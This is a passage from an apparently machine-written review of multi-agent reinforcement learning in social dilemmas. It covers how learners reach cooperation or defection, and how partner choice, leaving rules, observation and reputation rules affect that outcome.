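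If one agent starts at 0.55 and its partner at 0.45, the pair settles at neither extreme. The first agent plays tit-for-tat, meets a defector, and lowers its estimate to 0.495. The second meets a reciprocator and raises its estimate to 0.505. They have now swapped roles, and they swap again after every later encounter.

The discount factor affects the size of each outcome's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which learning leads to that outcome. At δ = 0.5, cooperation and defection have basins of equal size. At δ = 0.9, a pair fails to cooperate only if both agents' starting estimates are below 1/18. If starting estimates are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, this happens to 1 pair in 324. When only one agent starts that low, one encounter with a reciprocator raises its estimate to at least 0.1, and both agents soon play tit-for-tat.

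Most learners find cooperation harder than this, because they don't start out with tit-for-tat ready to use and have to learn each response separately.

### Why a whole population can end at one extreme

The same smoothing rule can drive a whole population to an extreme. In *Interpersonal trust*, Meylahn, Mandjes and den Boer (2024) use a model with six premises to prove that a finite population of such learners will, with probability one, end up all trusting or all doubting.

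- **Matching.** In each round, chance picks two agents to play, and every pair is equally likely. Meylahn and colleagues expect the result to hold on any network that connects all the agents, but give only an outline of the proof for that case.
- **The game.** Each agent chooses to trust, which covers both placing trust and honouring it, or to doubt, which covers both withholding trust and abusing it. This is a coordination game, in which trusting pays more against a partner that trusts and doubting pays more against a partner that doubts.
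- **Random payoffs.** The payoffs change from round to round but follow the same distributions for every agent. Each agent sees its own payoffs before it chooses, but not its partner's.
- **Beliefs.** An agent holds one number, its estimate of the probability that a random member of the population will trust. After playing, it updates this number by exponential smoothing with a constant learning rate.
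- **Short-sighted choice.** The agent takes the action with the higher expected payoff in the current round. It ignores any effect on how others will behave later.
- **Response to beliefs.** Because payoffs vary, any belief strictly between 0 and 1 leaves some chance of either action, and a higher belief never makes trusting less likely. An agent that is certain others will trust also trusts, and an agent that is certain others will doubt also doubts. There is also a mild technical condition on how the chance of trusting changes near these two ends.

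The proof combines two facts. From any mixture of beliefs, agents have some chance of making matching choices until all beliefs are close to 0 or all are close to 1. From there, they have some chance of never deviating again, because each further round of matching choices makes a deviation less likely. For example, if two agents each trust with a probability equal to their belief, both beliefs are 0.05, and the learning rate is 0.1, the chance that neither ever trusts again is about 36%. If one of them does, the process starts over, and the chance that every attempt to settle fails shrinks to zero as the number of attempts grows.

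The result holds even when beliefs move towards the middle on average. Meylahn and colleagues give a two-agent example in which beliefs in parts of the range tend, on average, towards 1/2. The agents still can't stay there, because each observation is either trust or doubt. With a learning rate of 0.1, an agent at 0.5 moves to 0.45 or 0.55 after its next encounter. Near 0 or 1, the most likely observation barely changes an agent's belief. Random payoffs also stop the otherwise endless swapping of roles described above, since sooner or later both agents make the same choice for long enough to settle.

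The theorem therefore allows different populations to end at different extremes, but rules out a lasting split within one population. It does not determine how long a population takes to settle. In preliminary simulations, two agents took about 100, 250 and 5,000 rounds to settle under three settings. Under a fourth, with the slowest convergence, Meylahn and colleagues considered it unsafe to assume that the pair had settled after 10,000 rounds.

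Chance mattered most in small populations and with high learning rates. The outcome depended more on the distribution of payoffs as the population grew or the learning rate fell. Meylahn and colleagues suggest that agents whose payoffs favour doubt would do better with a short memory, because a few lucky encounters could then lead to lasting trust.

A single agent that never learns can determine the outcome for everyone. If it always trusts, universal doubt is impossible and the other agents end up trusting. An agent that always doubts has the opposite effect.

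A one-round prisoner's dilemma does not satisfy the premises, because defecting earns more whatever the partner does. A repeated dilemma comes closer if each agent commits to either tit-for-tat or always defect for the whole encounter and the discount factor δ is above 1/3. At δ = 0.5, tit-for-tat earns 6 over the encounter against tit-for-tat and 1 against always defect, while always defect earns 5 against tit-for-tat and 2 against always defect. Each strategy is then the best reply to itself, as in a coordination game.

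The resemblance also requires that agents can tell which strategy a partner has used and that they have no third option. If they could also cooperate unconditionally, doing so would earn as much as tit-for-tat among reciprocators, so unconditional cooperators could become common and defectors could exploit them. Finally, payoffs must vary. If each agent's discount factor varied independently between 1/3 and 1 from one encounter to the next, its threshold for playing tit-for-tat would range from 1 down to 0, and an agent with any belief in between could choose either strategy.

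### Cooperation by a lucky run

Agents can also reach an extreme without forming any expectations about their partners. In 2002, Michael Macy and Andreas Flache described a process they called stochastic collusion, in which two learners drift by chance from a mostly uncooperative state into lasting cooperation. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) replicates Macy and Flache's model.

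Each agent has a single probability of cooperating, p, and a fixed aspiration level. If an action earns more than the aspiration level, the agent becomes more likely to repeat it, and otherwise less likely. Agents ignore their partner's actions and payoffs. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, an aspiration level of 2 and a learning rate l, p changes as follows.

| Outcome of the round | Change in each agent's p |
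|---|---|
| Both cooperate | + l(1 − p)/2 |
| Both defect | + l(1 − p)/2 |
| Only one defects | − l · p |

Mutual cooperation earns each agent 3 points, which reinforces cooperating. Mutual defection earns each agent 1 point, which weakens defecting. If only one agent defects, it earns 4 points, which reinforces defecting, while the other earns 0, which weakens cooperating. When both agents have the same probability p of cooperating, the increases and decreases in p balance on average if p² + p = 1/2, so p is about 0.37. Pairs below this value tend to move up towards it, and pairs above it tend to move down.

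Chance can move a pair away from p = 0.37. With a learning rate of 0.5, five consecutive rounds in which both agents make the same choice raise p to about 0.85. If only one agent then defects, p halves, but this becomes less likely as p rises. At p = 0.9, Izquierdo and colleagues calculate a 44% chance that neither agent ever defects again. If one of them does defect, p can climb again, so the pair eventually ends in full cooperation with probability one.

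The learning rate determines whether this happens in a reasonable time. In 1,000 runs at a learning rate of 0.5, almost all pairs cooperated nearly all the time after 512 rounds. At a learning rate of 1/16, the same climb from 0.37 to 0.85 takes about 45 matching rounds in a row, and most pairs were still near 0.37 after more than two million rounds. A researcher who stopped there would report moderate, unsaturated behaviour, although the theory predicts eventual full cooperation.

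The aspiration level determines whether there is one extreme or two. At an aspiration level of 0.5, the 1 point from mutual defection also counts as a success, so defection can reinforce itself. Izquierdo and colleagues started pairs at p = 0.9 with a learning rate of 0.5. About 70% of the pairs ended in full cooperation and 30% in full defection, an example of divergence between runs.

Small mistakes favour defection in this model. A single mistaken defection is enough to move both agents away from near-full cooperation. Near full defection, an agent that cooperates by mistake earns 0 while its partner earns 4, which pushes both closer to defection. Only simultaneous attempts to cooperate by both agents can help them escape defection. In simulations with an aspiration level of 0.5, mutual defection appeared to be the only outcome that remained as mistakes became very rare.

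Barfuss and Meylahn's Q-learners could learn win-stay-lose-shift, a policy that restores cooperation after a mistake, but Macy and Flache's agents have no such policy. Nothing deters either agent from defecting, and they keep cooperating only because cooperation has satisfied their aspirations so far.

### Reputation and abrupt change on a lattice

Reputation can also amplify small differences between populations. Zheng and colleagues describe earlier work that combined reputation with Q-learning in a trust game on a lattice. *Emergence of cooperation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma on a lattice of 100 by 100 agents with opposite edges joined. In each round, each agent chooses one action and plays it against its four nearest neighbours. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get 0. If only one agent defects, the defector gets 1 + b and the cooperator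 gets −b, so an agent always gets b more by defecting. Zhao and colleagues call b the temptation.

An agent's state is the number of cooperators among itself and its four neighbours, from 0 to 5. It also has a reputation between 0 and 1, which rises by a fixed step when it cooperates and falls by the same step when it defects. The agents learn by the standard Q-learning update, with a learning rate of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.9 and an exploration rate of 1%. However, the update uses a mixed reward in place of the agent's own payoff:

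reward = (1 − ρ) × own payoff + ρ × neighbours' average payoff

Here ρ is the average reputation of the four neighbours. An agent learns to increase only its own payoff when its neighbours all have a reputation of 0, and only its neighbours' payoffs when they all have a reputation of 1. A Q-learner learns whatever raises its reward, so changing the reward changes its goal, and these agents are not purely selfish. Zhao and colleagues treat reputation as information that affects learning, and emphasise that it leaves the game's payoffs unchanged. Giving neighbours' payoffs a fixed weight, unrelated to reputation, would help to separate the effect of reputation from the effect of caring about neighbours.

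Zhao and colleagues estimate how good the neighbours' reputation must be for cooperating to bring the higher immediate reward. Cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by b. It also raises the neighbours' average payoff by (1 + b)/4, because each neighbour plays only one of its four games against this agent. Weighting the two effects by 1 − ρ and ρ gives the condition

ρ > 4b/(1 + 5b).

At b = 0.47, the threshold is 0.56. If every neighbour's reputation is either 0 or 1, at least three of the four must have a reputation of 1. When b is below 1/3, two are enough. An agent at the corner of a square block of cooperators has only two neighbours inside the block, which helps explain why small clusters are more fragile when the temptation is high.

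At every reputation step Zhao and colleagues tested, the population could reach full cooperation when the temptation b was 0.42 or less. At higher temptations, it switched abruptly to full defection. Near b = 0.47 with a reputation step of 0.5, some populations ended in full defection and others reached about 80% cooperation, depending on the random starting conditions.

In both cases, defection spread at first. If a cluster of cooperators survived and became large enough, it grew and merged with others, which took tens of millions of steps in one example. If the clusters disappeared, cooperation did not recover. A simplified calculation based on pairs of neighbours also produced an abrupt switch, at a temptation of about 0.45.

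In a cooperative population at b = 0.45, agents on average preferred to cooperate when at least two of the five agents in their neighbourhood were cooperating. In a defecting population, agents on average preferred to defect in every state. But these defectors had rarely been among cooperators, so their Q-table entries for such states were still largely the random values they started with. A Q-learner can therefore choose the same action almost every time in a state it has learned almost nothing about.

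Zhao and colleagues also report that the histogram of reputations at b = 0.47 had two peaks, with most agents near 0 or near 1, and interpret this as polarisation into persistent defectors and persistent cooperators. The histogram is weak evidence for this. Because reputations change in steps of 0.5, they soon take only the values 0, 0.5 and 1, and even agents that chose by tossing a coin would spend two thirds of their time at 0 or 1. Pooling cooperative and defecting populations would also produce two peaks, even if neither population was split. The images of the lattice are better evidence because they show small groups of defectors surviving in populations that mostly cooperated.

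Faster learning reduced cooperation in this model. With b = 0.42 and a reputation step of 0.2, raising the learning rate moved the population from high cooperation to full defection. But Meylahn and colleagues found that fast learning could help a population whose payoffs favour doubt, and in Macy and Flache's model fast learning speeds up escape from partial defection. So the effect of the learning rate depends on what agents learn and where they start.

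### When moving to an extreme is harmful

With the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, a population's average payoff per round is 1 plus twice its cooperation rate, however cooperation is distributed among the agents. At 50% cooperation the average is always 2, and polarisation affects only how the payoffs are divided. Avoiding extremes has no value in itself, since two agents that each cooperate with probability 0.37 earn about 1.73 a round but would earn 3 each if both always cooperated.

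Policy saturation is harmful when it keeps an agent at a bad response. A policy-gradient agent with a single probability p learns about cooperating only when it cooperates, and its average adjustment is proportional to p(1 − p). At p = 0.01, it learns from the benefits of cooperation about 25 times more slowly than at p = 0.5. This slow learning also helps keep a good policy in place. An agent saturated at tit-for-tat gives its partner a strong reason to cooperate, whereas one saturated at unconditional cooperation is easy to exploit.

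Divergence between runs harms the pairs that end in defection and makes testing unreliable. If 30% of pairs end in full defection, as in Izquierdo and colleagues' example, a designer who tests five pairs has a 17% chance of seeing none of them fail.

The harm from a split depends largely on which agents meet. With random pairing and equal numbers, persistent cooperators earn 1.5 a round on average and persistent defectors 2.5. Agents that choose their partners may be able to avoid this exploitation. In a population of different language models, a split may also reflect differences that existed before the agents met, so changing how they learn from each other may not remove it.

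Full cooperation can also harm outsiders. For example, customers are better off when pricing algorithms fully defect against each other than when they cooperate.

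## Fixed, random and chosen partners

In a population with both cooperators and defectors, each agent's payoff depends on whom it plays. Partner matching, the rule that decides who plays whom, also affects whether agents learn to cooperate. A selfish learner has a lasting reason to cooperate only if its actions now affect how partners treat it later. Fixing pairs, pairing agents at random and letting agents choose their partners create this link in different ways.

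### What a defector stands to lose

In a fixed pair, a player whose partner defects can retaliate in the next round. This threat can sustain cooperation if the players are patient enough.

Under random pairing, each agent gets a randomly drawn partner every round. In a population of 20, a victim has a 1 in 19 chance of meeting the same defector in the next round. Most retaliation therefore hits another agent, and the defector keeps its extra point and loses almost nothing. Another agent could retaliate on the victim's behalf, but only if it knew what the defector had done.

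When agents can choose their partners, a defector faces two further threats, because other agents can avoid it and its current partner can leave. Suppose that each agent picks one partner a round, picks only agents that cooperated in the last round, and never retaliates. If everyone cooperates, an agent plays two games a round on average, one that it starts and one that another agent starts, and earns 6 points. An agent that begins to defect earns 8 in the first round. After that nobody picks it, so it plays only the game it starts. Its partners still cooperate, but it earns 4 a round, 2 less than if it had kept cooperating.

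Leaving is a weaker threat because the defector gets a new partner. If agents cooperate with strangers, the defector can exploit them one after another. Leaving deters defection only if the next partner is likely to treat the defector worse than the last one did. That can happen because the next partner knows the defector's record, because agents defect against all strangers, or because most of the agents looking for a partner are defectors.

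### Choosing among visible records

Anastassacos and colleagues compared random pairing with free choice. Under free choice, each agent saw every other agent's last action and picked one of them for a single round of the dilemma. The agent it picked could not refuse, and several agents could pick the same partner. Each agent had two neural networks, one for picking partners and one for playing, and learned only from the payoffs. Agents picked at random 10% of the time, and the discount factor was 0.99.

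Under random pairing, the agents soon learned to defect and never learned to cooperate. When agents could choose their partners, populations went through four phases. The average course over 14 runs was as follows.

| Starts at about episode | How agents pick partners | How they play |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost at random | Nearly all learn to defect |
| 2,500 | They increasingly pick recent cooperators | They defect on the cooperators they pick |
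| 5,000 | Mostly recent cooperators | Exploitation falls as some agents learn to retaliate, and mutual cooperation grows |
| 15,000 | Recent cooperators about 90% of the time | Most encounters are mutual cooperation, and most agents play tit-for-tat |

Agents first learned to find cooperators in order to exploit them. This still helped cooperation, because cooperators then played more games than defectors. No payoff is negative, so extra games never lower an agent's total, but they raise it only if the agent isn't exploited in all of them. Tit-for-tat attracts partners by cooperating with recent cooperators, and it avoids constant exploitation by defecting against recent defectors, which leaves an exploiter with 1 point instead of 4.

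As tit-for-tat spread, a defector could no longer tell whether the cooperator it picked would tolerate exploitation. But a tit-for-tat agent that punished a defector then had a defection on its own one-action record, so others were less likely to pick it in the next round. Unconditional cooperators avoided this disadvantage and still benefited when others punished defectors. They earned the most in the third phase, when inequality was also greatest. Anastassacos and colleagues found it surprising that most agents nevertheless adopted tit-for-tat, and they argue that cooperation would be unstable without it.

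More exploration, or random play, moved populations through the phases faster but left them less cooperative at the end. With too little exploration, agents did not reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes.

The experiment shows that partner choice can produce cooperation among learners that fail to cooperate when partners are fixed or random. It does not show that random pairing is worse than fixed pairing, because when Anastassacos and colleagues trained just two agents together, both learned to defect every time. Neither agent could learn win-stay-lose-shift, the strategy behind the high cooperation rates of Barfuss and Meylahn's pairs.

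### Learning when to leave

Free partner choice requires that agents can observe the whole population and play with anyone they like, whether or not the other agent agrees. Leung and Turrini (2024), in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, replaced free choice with a simple option to leave. Before each round, either member of a pair could end the encounter, and the available agents were then paired at random.

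Each population had 20 agents, and results with 40 and 60 were practically the same. Agents played 20 rounds per episode with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so exploiting a cooperator earned one point more than in Anastassacos and colleagues' game. They used Q-learning with Boltzmann exploration, in which the probability of an action rises smoothly with its estimated value. Each agent saw its current partner's last action, which a new partner had taken towards someone else.

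An agent that responds only to this one action can learn one of four rules for leaving: always stay, always switch, leave defectors, or leave cooperators. The rule of leaving defectors and staying with cooperators is called Out-for-Tat. Earlier work had shown that cooperation can survive when researchers force all agents to follow this rule. Leung and Turrini asked whether agents would learn it on their own.

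The agents learned Out-for-Tat before they learned to cooperate. For about the first 500 episodes, they learned to defect and changed partners most of the time. Out-for-Tat and always staying with the same partner then spread while most agents were still defecting. Between about 3,000 and 20,000 episodes, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation began to replace defection. Nearly 80% of agents cooperated after 100,000 episodes, and in longer runs the rate settled at around 85%.

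Leung and Turrini suggest that Out-for-Tat is easier to learn than tit-for-tat because any agent benefits from staying with a cooperator, whatever it plans to do next, and loses nothing by leaving a defector. Once agents follow the rule, two cooperators that meet by chance stay together, while a defector loses each cooperator after one round. When Leung and Turrini forced all agents to use Out-for-Tat, mutual defection fell faster, but the final level of cooperation was again a little over 80%. Having to learn the rule therefore slowed the fall in mutual defection but apparently had little effect on the final level of cooperation.

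### Loyalty to defectors

Agents that always stay with their partners may hinder cooperation, since a defector does not risk losing them. *To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty* (Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini, 2024) studied such agents in a network of 1,000 agents with an average of 30 neighbours each. Agents used Q-learning only to decide whether to keep or break a link. Each agent either cooperated with all its neighbours or defected against all of them, and from time to time it copied a neighbour, more often one with a higher total payoff.

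The outcome depended on how often agents reconsidered their links compared with how often they reconsidered whether to cooperate. When links changed slowly, defectors earned high payoffs from cooperating neighbours, and other agents copied the defectors. When links changed fast enough, cooperators cut off the defectors before this happened, and the population reached full cooperation. More neighbours made this harder, because each cooperator had more links to cut.

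Only two leaving rules survived in the prisoner's dilemma, Out-for-Tat and always staying. Almost all agents in fully cooperative populations used Out-for-Tat, while some in less cooperative populations used the loyal rule of always staying. This is the basis for the claim that agents need to unlearn loyalty. But Leung and colleagues also report that over 90% of agents learned Out-for-Tat early on in every case they show, and that some moved to loyalty later if cooperation declined. They conclude that the leaving rule and the level of cooperation develop together, and that neither causes the other on its own.

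The rewards in their model suggest that much of this loyalty is near-indifference between staying and leaving. An agent gets 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for exploiting a cooperator, and −1 for cooperating with a defector. When a link breaks, one of the two agents, chosen by coin toss, gets a new random neighbour and the reward from playing with it, while the other gets 0. If a share x of the population cooperates, a defector linked to another defector gets 0 by staying and, on average, ½ · 2x = x by leaving. When x is near 0, the two options are worth almost the same, and small errors decide which one a Q-learner ranks higher. Loyalty in a defecting population may therefore be more a result of the lack of cooperators than a cause of it.

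### Defecting on strangers

In Leung and Turrini's experiment, a defector's new partner could see its last action, so a tit-for-tat player could punish it at once. *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) removed this protection. Agents knew nothing about a new partner in the first round of an encounter. From the second round on, they could respond to the partner's previous action towards them, and they could use a different policy from the one they used with strangers. The population size, payoffs and number of rounds did not change.

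Within about 100 episodes, agents learned to defect on strangers. They also learned to stay after the first round, since a new partner would also defect. By then, a few agents were already cooperating with each other in later rounds. Much later, most agents learned to cooperate from the second round on, by tit-for-tat or unconditional cooperation, and many learned to leave partners that defected in those rounds. Cooperation reached about 75% after five million episodes. Leung and Turrini's agents, which could see a new partner's last action, did slightly better after only 100,000 episodes.

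Defecting on strangers protects cooperation because it makes agents lose points when they change partners. If all agents cooperated from the first round, an exploiter could defect on a new partner every round and earn 5 each time, while cooperators earned 3. No discount factor would make cooperation worthwhile, because the exploiter's next partner would always cooperate too. If every encounter instead begins with one or two rounds of mutual defection, an exploiter earns only 1 point in each of those rounds before it can exploit its new partner. The table compares an agent that stays and cooperates with one that defects as soon as its partner cooperates and then leaves, assuming that all partners follow this custom.

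| Rounds of defection at the start | Cooperator's total over 20 rounds | Exploiter's total over 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 100 |
| 1 | 58 | 60 |
| 2 | 56 | 44 |

Cooperators bear this loss once per partner, whereas exploiters bear it again every time they move on. One round of defection deters exploiters if the discount factor is at least (T − R)/(R − P), the same threshold as for win-stay-lose-shift. With the payoffs in Russell and colleagues' game, this threshold is 1, so one round is just too little for any discount factor below 1. Two rounds would be enough at any discount factor above about 0.62.

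Theorists call this opening a hazing period. Their analysis covers two players who start again from the beginning whenever one of them deviates, and Russell and colleagues note that under this rule their game has no cooperative equilibrium with only one round of hazing. Their agents cooperated anyway, probably because cooperators stay together, so an exploiter who leaves its partner finds mostly defectors looking for a new one. If a share q of the agents looking for partners would cooperate in the second round, the exploiter averages (1 + 5q + 1 − q)/2 = 1 + 2q points a round. This equals the cooperators' 3 points only if q is 1, and at q = 0.5 it is 2. In the simulation that Russell and colleagues describe in detail, the cooperative agents had all paired up with one another by five million episodes, so defectors could meet only other defectors.

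Agents learned to defect on strangers long before cooperation became common, because defecting is the better reply to an unknown partner whose later behaviour does not depend on it. This hazing protected cooperation by deterrence, but only as a by-product.

Agents nearly always defected when they first met, and about a quarter were still changing partners after each round at the end of training, so first meetings could account for most of the missing cooperation. When Russell and colleagues let agents use a separate policy for the second round too, most learned to defect in both of the first two rounds, and cooperation reached only about 60% after ten million episodes. They attribute the drop to learning being harder when more strategies are available. The longer hazing period must also have lowered the rate directly, since every new pair spent more rounds defecting.

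### When changing partners helps

Random pairing leads to universal defection in the experiments by Anastassacos and colleagues and by Leung and Turrini. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021) found nearly the reverse in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*. They simulated 1,000 selfish learners with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. When the learners stayed in fixed pairs, most pairs ended in mutual defection, and the average payoff was only slightly above 1. When the learners got random new partners before every learning step, the average payoff first fell and then rose to 3, the payoff for full cooperation.

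Part of the explanation is that even a brief encounter gave a victim ample time to retaliate. Partners met for only one learning step, but in that step they played a repeated game of 10,000 rounds on average.

Each learner's policy set its probability of cooperating based on the last round, and these probabilities started at random values. After an encounter, the learner moved its policy slightly in the direction that would have raised its payoff against that partner. McAvoy and colleagues also analysed a simpler version in which a policy consists of p, the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperates, and s, the probability of cooperating after the partner defects. Tit-for-tat has p = 1 and s = 0.

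At first, most agents meet partners that do not reward cooperation, so the population drifts towards defection. Meeting a partner that always defects lowers an agent's s but leaves its p unchanged, because the agent never uses p against such a partner. Agents that started with a high p therefore become more like tit-for-tat players as defection spreads.

When two of these agents meet, the effect is strong. Take an agent whose s has fallen to almost zero, and a partner that never forgives a defection but answers cooperation with probability q. In a very long game, the agent's payoff changes with s at a rate of

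(4q − 1)/(1 − pq).

The numerator is the net value of one cooperative move, which loses 1 point and, with probability q, gains 4 in the next round. The denominator accounts for the further rounds of cooperation that the partner's response can set off. If p and q are both 0.9, the rate is about 14. Against a partner that always defects, q is 0 and the rate is −1. One meeting with another reciprocator can thus outweigh more than a dozen meetings with defectors. As reciprocators become more forgiving, they also give defectors more reason to cooperate, and cooperation spreads.

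If neither agent in a fixed pair starts out close enough to tit-for-tat, they have no third agent from which to learn that cooperation brings higher payoffs. In a large population, some agents will almost certainly start that close, and everyone eventually meets them.

The two sets of results with random pairing differ in several assumptions.

| | Anastassacos and colleagues | McAvoy and colleagues |
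|---|---|---|
| Rounds with the same partner | 1 | About 10,000 |
| Who can retaliate | A later partner | The victim |
| Starting point | Untrained networks | Policies from the whole range, some close to tit-for-tat |
| Updating | From sampled payoffs | From the exact effect of a small change against the latest partner |
| Outcome | Universal defection | Full cooperation |

The length of the encounter is probably the most important difference. If partners separate after one round and know nothing of each other's past, cooperating always lowers an agent's payoff, and neither varied starting policies nor exact updating can change that. Long encounters are not enough by themselves, because the fixed pairs had them too. Varied starting policies are also necessary, and McAvoy and colleagues point out that a population in which everyone begins by always defecting would never stop. Calculating the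 best direction for each policy change exactly matters less, since cooperation also emerged when each agent tried a random nearby policy and kept it if it did better against the current partner. That comparison was still free of error, however, unlike a Q-learner's estimates.

McAvoy and colleagues write of "flexibility in partner choice", but their agents could neither pick nor leave their partners, so partner choice plays no part in the disagreement. The benefit came from turnover in partners, which does not help in every game. In games where two players do best by taking different roles, such as one always giving way to the other, fixed pairs learned better than the population did, because agents that keep changing partners struggle to agree on who takes which role.

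### Teaching defectors or isolating them

A high cooperation rate under partner choice could mean that defectors have learned to cooperate, or that cooperators have found each other and left the defectors to play among themselves. Sorting alone can reverse which group earns more, even if no agent changes how it plays. Suppose that 16 of 20 agents always cooperate, 4 always defect, and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Under random pairing, cooperators average 2.37 a round and defectors 4.37. Once the cooperators have paired up with each other and stayed together, they earn 3 a round and the defectors earn 1.

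Sorting gives the four defectors a reason to change but may deprive them of the experience they need to learn to cooperate. To get that experience, two of them would have to try cooperating at the same time, as in a fixed pair stuck in mutual defection, and they would also have to be partnered with each other.

In the experiments where agents learned both how to play and whom to play with, most defectors changed their behaviour. Leung and Turrini kept the same 20 agents throughout each run. Most defected in the early phases, but in the run described in detail only two defectors remained after 100,000 episodes, so the others must have learned to cooperate. Sorting helped because early pairs of cooperators survived by staying together while defection was common. Exploration then brought defectors into contact with tit-for-tat players.

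It is less clear whether the remaining defectors form a lasting excluded group. In the later phases, defectors themselves made most of the decisions to leave a partner, so they kept returning to the pool of available agents instead of settling into pairs. Leung and Turrini classify agents by which action has the higher Q-value, as do Russell and colleagues, so an agent whose two values are nearly equal can change category by chance.

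*Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado, 2023) used only two agents, which ruled out sorting. Each agent learned how to play and whether to connect to the other, and they played only if both wanted to connect. Disconnected agents earned 0, the same as for mutual defection. Ostracism here means connecting to a partner that has just cooperated and disconnecting from one that has just defected. In some conditions the researchers fixed part of one agent's policy in advance, and they ran every condition with 15 random seeds.

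| What one agent does from the start | Result |
|---|---|
| Learns everything, like its partner | Mutual defection, however often agents can disconnect |
| Always ostracises defectors, but learns how to play | Mutual defection |
| Always cooperates, but learns when to connect | Cooperation collapses, unless agents can disconnect in every round |
| Plays tit-for-tat, but learns when to connect | Mutual cooperation in most runs, whether or not agents can disconnect |

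Ostracism helped an existing cooperator teach its partner to cooperate, but it did not create cooperation by itself, since an agent that disconnects from defectors can still defect. When the unconditional cooperator could disconnect in every round, cooperation fell after about 100,000 episodes and then recovered as that agent learned to ostracise. Freezing the connection policies at their random starting values prevented the recovery, so the opportunity to disconnect was not enough without a learned rule for using it.

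On average, unconditional cooperators applied the rule loosely. They tried to connect 63% of the time after their partner had cooperated and 40% of the time after it had defected. Exploiting a cooperator gave a payoff of 2, and mutual cooperation gave 1. A partner that always wanted to connect would therefore earn about 0.8 a round by defecting and 0.63 by cooperating, so the average rule would not deter it from defecting. The average probably combines runs in which the cooperator became much more selective with runs in which it did not. Ueshima and colleagues found that tit-for-tat players, who could already punish within the game, mostly stayed connected to defectors.

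With more than two agents, teaching and sorting can happen together. In *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren and Zeng, 2024), agents on a lattice could accept or refuse to play with each of their four neighbours. They came to prefer cooperative neighbours, and agents with similar strategies formed clusters. The agents could not move, so clusters could grow only if some agents changed how they played. But the agents' reward also depended on how well the alternative action was doing across the population, which gave them information about cooperation that an isolated defector would otherwise lack.

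When Leung and colleagues forced all agents in their network to follow Out-for-Tat and let links change very quickly, cooperation fell again. Cooperators had cut every link to the defectors, some of whom remained in isolated pairs. Agents could not break their last link and could copy only their neighbours, so these defectors had no one to learn cooperation from. Cooperation did not fall when agents learned their own leaving rules, probably because they sometimes broke good links and kept bad ones, which left defectors in contact with cooperators.

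## Own experience, third-party observation and shared reputations

In most of the partner-choice experiments, agents could see a potential partner's last action, even if it was towards another agent. Agents that interact in private lack this information. They may have only their own record of how each partner treated them, or they may also observe some games between other agents or consult a public reputation, a label that a shared rule assigns to every agent and that everyone can see. With only a private record, an agent can respond to a partner based on how that partner has treated it, which is called direct reciprocity. Observation and public reputations also let it take into account how the partner has treated others, which is called indirect reciprocity.

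### Private records

Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, tested whether private records are enough. In each round, each of 30 agents picked a partner and played the dilemma with it, under the rules and payoffs of the free-choice experiment described earlier. Each agent had two policies: a neural network for picking a partner, based on the last recorded action of each of the other 29 agents, and a Q-table for deciding whether to cooperate, based only on the current partner's last recorded action.

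With private records, an agent remembered only the last action that each other agent had taken against it. Mutual cooperation stayed below 20% of games when only the agent that had picked its partner updated its selection policy after the game, and rose above 40% when both agents did.

Private records work poorly partly because any two agents rarely meet. Thirty agents form 435 pairs but play only 30 games a round. If they picked partners at random, two particular agents would meet about once every 14.5 rounds, or about once every 24.5 rounds in a population of 50. By the time they met again, either could have changed its policy.

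Private records also do little to deter exploitation. When an agent exploits a partner, only the victim's record changes. The other 28 agents still rely on whatever the exploiter last did to them, and losing one partner matters less to the exploiter in a larger population.

With so little information, the agents in the experiment kept returning to partners they already knew, and picked only 1.5 different partners per episode on average. This made them vulnerable when a familiar partner changed its policy, and their records of everyone else went out of date. After about 5,000 episodes, exploitation of a cooperator was the most common outcome, and most agents ended up always defecting.

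### One observer per game

Agents cooperated much more even when they had complete information only some of the time. Leung and colleagues first gave them a fixed probability of using global information, meaning every agent's true last action, instead of their private records. At a probability of 0.3, mutual cooperation settled at around 85%, and at 0.8 it matched the level reached with full information.

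In the Observer Model, one randomly chosen third agent watches each game and records what both players did. Each agent therefore observes one game per round on average and updates its records twice as often. The table compares this update rate with the cooperation that agents reached when both partners updated their selection policies. The values in the third column were calculated for agents that pick partners at random.

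| Agents | Observers per game | Average rounds between updates of one record | Mutual cooperation late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 14.5 | Above 40% |
| 30 | 1 | 7.3 | Over 90% |
| 50 | 1 | 12.3 | About 85% |
| 50 | 2 | 8.2 | Over 90% |

Observation probably helps more by informing agents about partners they don't pick than by updating records more often. An agent with only private records learns nothing about the agents it avoids, whereas a random observer keeps learning about the whole population. With one observer per game, agents picked 4.26 different partners per episode on average. More frequent updates can't be the whole explanation, because cooperation is about twice as common in the third row as in the first, even though the records are almost as old.

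Cooperation still took a long time to emerge. Averaged over 20 simulations, mutual cooperation and exploitation were about equally common until episode 12,500. Tit-for-tat then spread, which made defecting less profitable, and from about episode 17,000 over 90% of games ended in mutual cooperation. When the exploration rate was 5% instead of 1%, agents learned faster, but mutual cooperation stayed below 80% because more agents became unconditional cooperators, whom defectors could exploit.

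An observer in this model records only the action, so punishing a defector still looks the same as exploiting a cooperator.

### Rules for assigning a public reputation

An agent's public reputation can take its partner's reputation into account. In the usual models, every agent is either good or bad, and a rule assigns a new reputation after each game based on the agent's action and its partner's reputation. Each of the four combinations of action and partner's reputation can be judged good or bad, so there are 16 such rules. The table shows the four compared in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2022).

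| What the agent did | Stern judging | Simple standing | Shunning | Image scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated with a good partner | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Defected against a good partner | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Cooperated with a bad partner | Bad | Good | Bad | Good |
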